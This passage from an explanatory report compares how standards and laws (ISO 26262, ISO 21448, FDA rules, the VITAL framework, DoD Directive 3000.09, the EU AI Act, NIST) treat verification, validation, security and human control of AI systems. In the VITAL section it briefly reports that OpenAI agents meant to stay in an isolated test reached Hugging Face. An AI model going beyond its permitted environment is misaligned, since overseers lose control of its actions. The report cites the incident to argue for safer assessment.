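Car makers divide the same questions among several standards. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as short circuits or software bugs. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily drivers or others could avoid the harm. These ratings determine a level from A to D, where D is the strictest, unlike in aviation, where A is.

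The rating for avoidance puts numbers on human control, which standards rarely do. If a fault could kill people in a common driving situation, it gets level D when fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, C when at least 90% could, and B when at least 99% could. An optimistic assumption about drivers therefore reduces the work the standard requires on the system. Uber's engineers made this kind of assumption when they left hard braking to an operator who often looked away.

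ISO 26262 also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed a driver-assistance architect who aims for no more than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which matches the standard's hardware target for level D. But this hardware target does not limit how often a working camera and network misclassify a pedestrian as a shadow.

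ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the intended function is inadequate or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. The Tempe crash fits both descriptions, as does the emergency brake that stops for an overhead sign. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers redesign the system to deal with known hazards and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. This is validation in nearly the sense of the 2015 paper, with φ as the most likely source of the problem. The standard leaves the manufacturer to set and justify the acceptable level of risk.

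Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the EU law on approving fully automated vehicles, mentions an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 10,000 cars driving 3,000 hours each.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for components that use AI, including how to set their safety requirements, manage their data and argue that they are safe. It supplements the standard on faults and the standard on harm without a fault, since a learned component can contribute to either. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs.

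Security has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021). Engineers list what an attacker could damage and estimate how feasible each attack is, for instance from the time, expertise and equipment it would take. The standard is voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cybersecurity before their new vehicles can be approved. The regulation applies in the EU, Japan and some other places, but not in the United States.

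UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case must address, but it prescribes neither particular tests nor a passing score. It also applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a manufacturer can't rely on an attentive driver to make up for a weakness in the safety case. Of these five documents, it does the most to make somebody responsible for what the other four leave uncovered. But it is voluntary, and US federal law does not require car makers to follow it or any of the ISO standards here.

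### Medical devices: validation for an intended use

In medicine, validation always refers to an *intended use*, the manufacturer's statement of what a device is for and who should use it on whom. Since February 2026, the quality rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, making its requirements legally binding on device makers. To validate a device, its maker has to show that the finished product can meet the needs of its intended use.

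Suppose software detects 90% of strokes on brain scans. Among 50 stroke patients, it will miss about five. If its intended use is to move urgent scans to the front of the queue, a specialist still reads the five missed scans, only later. If it is used instead to send patients home without a specialist's opinion, those five patients go home. Verification gives the same result for both uses because the software and its error rate are the same, but evidence that validates the first use doesn't validate the second.

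A manufacturer that retrains a learned device normally needs to make a new submission to the FDA if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, provides an alternative by letting the manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes it describes without a new submission, provided the device keeps its intended use. Non-binding FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their risks and benefits.

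Approving the plan means approving a procedure for checking future models, so a weakness in the procedure can affect every later version. Suppose the stroke software starts with a detection rate of 92%, and its plan accepts any update that scores at most two percentage points below the current version. Five updates could each pass and together lower the rate to 82%. A better rule would compare every update with the version the FDA originally authorised, which would keep the rate from falling below 90%.

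Section 524B of the same act also covers security, requiring makers of connected devices to plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. Control gets less specific treatment, mostly through usability engineering under the standard IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020). Manufacturers watch representative users work with the device and look for mistakes that could cause serious harm. These tests can show that a doctor misreads a warning, but they are less likely to show that she stops checking the device's output after a year of use.

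### What agents add

An agent that plans and uses tools can get the right answer in the wrong way. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for validating agents in drug development and clinical trials, which have separate rules from medical devices. They reviewed 113 sources, compared existing rules and standards, and interviewed 18 specialists. They found that current guidance covers intended use, data and monitoring fairly well, but gives much less detail on limiting an agent's tools or reconstructing what it did.

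VITAL therefore applies validation to the whole sequence of steps as well as the final output. In one example, a system ranks hospitals as sites for a trial. One part correctly extracts the trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves past recruitment figures, but the hand-off between them omits each hospital's current capacity, so the ranking is wrong even though it looks plausible. Testing the parts separately would not have caught this error, much as separate proofs missed the delay between the braking software and the brakes.

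The framework also scores risk, to decide how much evidence a use needs. An agent's autonomy gets a value A from 1 (retrieving information) to 10 (changing its own behaviour over time), and three multipliers adjust it:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

The first two multipliers run from 1 to 1.5, and the third from 1 to 3. A system that plans and carries out an analysis of disease patterns scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, which is just enough for the "high" category. An adviser whose recommendations directly affect a patient's care scores at least 5 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 15. That score would also put it in the "high" category, but a separate rule raises anything that directly affects patient care to at least "very high".

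The scores are less precise than they look. VITAL allows half-steps, and an assessor who gave the disease analysis 7.5 for autonomy would get a score of 9.4, which is "moderate". Burugupalli and colleagues call their multipliers illustrative and say further work should check whether different assessors reach the same results. So far, they have applied the framework to four examples of their own.

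Two of VITAL's rules seem more useful than its formula. The first is that assessors should base A on what an agent could reach through its tools, passwords and network connections if a safeguard failed, as well as on what it is supposed to do. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test, but some reached Hugging Face. The second is that assessors should score the risk before counting human review as a protection, and then test the review. Oversight counts as effective under VITAL only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A person who sees only the final ranking of hospitals has the authority to reject it, but not the information to notice that the capacity figures are missing.

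### Weapons: human judgement without a number

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is department policy, which binds the armed forces but which the department can revise without a vote in Congress. It requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests that should show a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. The ordinary test programme therefore includes a determined opponent, whereas the road standards deal with attackers separately.

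The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator before continuing. This resembles an operational design domain with a required response when the system reaches its limits. After operational testing, any further change requires new checks that critical safety features still work. The directive also calls for cybersecurity, protection against tampering, and controls that trained operators can readily understand and use to switch functions on and off.

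On control, the directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". The US government has argued at the United Nations that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgement need not mean manual control of each attack. This position resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that people can exercise control in advance, but their conditions would also require somebody in the chain to understand what the weapon can do. The directive approaches this condition through training and two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. Some defensive weapons under human supervision are exempt from the reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

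No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A UN group of governmental experts in Geneva has been negotiating elements of a possible agreement, with the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as its deadline. Its draft text refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term its critics prefer. The group works by consensus, so any participating state can block a result. The General Assembly needs only a majority and voted 166 to 3 for further talks in December 2024, but such resolutions are not binding.

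### The EU AI Act and the NIST framework

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies across sectors and has been law since August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Aviation and road vehicles get comparable requirements through their own rules, which is why EASA is drafting specifications. The Act excludes systems exclusively for military use.

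Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret or disregard the system's output, and stop the system in a safe state. The bank employee with 300 alerts an hour might formally have all of these abilities, and a stop button, but lack the time to use them. The article sets no time per decision and no minimum rate for catching errors. It is much more specific about most uses of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

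Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but developers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions to users. The security clause covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, which is very close to the 2015 definition. It names poisoned data, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality, but not hidden instructions. Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detailed methods, and their delay was one reason for postponing the dates.

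NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (version 1.0, 2023) is voluntary. It uses one term for all checking, "test, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV. The joint term reflects practice, since one trial can provide evidence for both of Boehm's questions, but it also makes it easier to report a great deal of TEVV without checking whether the requirement was right. The framework partly guards against this by defining validation separately, by reference to an intended use, and by having organisations describe the context before they measure anything. It also recommends that the people who verify and validate a system be different from those who test and evaluate it. For control, it calls for somebody to be clearly responsible for overriding or deactivating a system that departs from its intended use. But it does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies can both follow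 it and accept very different systems.

### Where the rules give numbers

The table names the main documents and their status in late 2026.

| Sector | Verification | Validation | Security | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | DO-178C (standard); ED-324 for learned components (draft) | EASA's 2024 concept paper (guidance); ED-324 (draft) | Regulation 2023/203 (law); report on AI security (draft) | 2024 concept paper (guidance); NPA 2025-07 (draft) |
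| Road | ISO 26262 (standard); ISO/PAS 8800 (provisional specification) | ISO 21448 and UL 4600 (standards); Regulation 2022/1426 (EU law) | ISO/SAE 21434 (standard); UN Regulation 155 (law where adopted) | Driver ratings in ISO 26262 (standard) |
| Medical devices (US) | FDA quality rules with ISO 13485 (law) | The same rules; section 515C for planned changes (law) | Section 524B (law) | IEC 62366-1 (standard) |
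| Weapons | Directive 3000.09 (US policy) | Directive 3000.09 (US policy); Article 36 reviews (law for member states) | Directive 3000.09 (US policy) | Directive 3000.09 (US policy); UN text (draft) |
| All sectors, EU | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 (law, not yet applicable) | AI Act, Article 9 (law, not yet applicable) | AI Act, Article 15 (law, not yet applicable) | AI Act, Article 14 (law, not yet applicable) |
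| All sectors, US | NIST framework (voluntary) | NIST framework (voluntary) | NIST framework (voluntary) | NIST framework (voluntary) |

Of the four questions, verification has the most numerical criteria. Aviation rules call for measuring test coverage of conventional code, and ISO 26262 limits the rate of hardware failures. For learned components, developers mostly propose their own figures. This is reasonable when a regulator must approve the figures, as with FDA submissions, but the assurance is much weaker when nobody has to approve them.

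Researchers come closest to measuring validation in medical devices, because a device's intended use identifies the patients and the decision involved. They can then count errors such as missed strokes. Aviation rules call for numerical bounds, but there is no final standard for producing them. Road standards largely let manufacturers decide how much risk is acceptable, although the EU gives an indicative limit on deaths. The weapons directive requires realistic tests, but its text doesn't set a passing score.

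None of these documents gives an acceptable rate of successful attacks, and it is hard to see how one could, because the rate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try. ISO/SAE 21434 does, however, grade the effort an attack would take.

Most of these rules could make control more measurable. EASA's guidance, Article 14 and Directive 3000.09 describe what a person should be able to do, whereas ISO 26262 addresses what share of drivers would avoid the harm. Regulators could set a similar figure for the bank employee or the pilot, and check it by planting errors or using a simulator.
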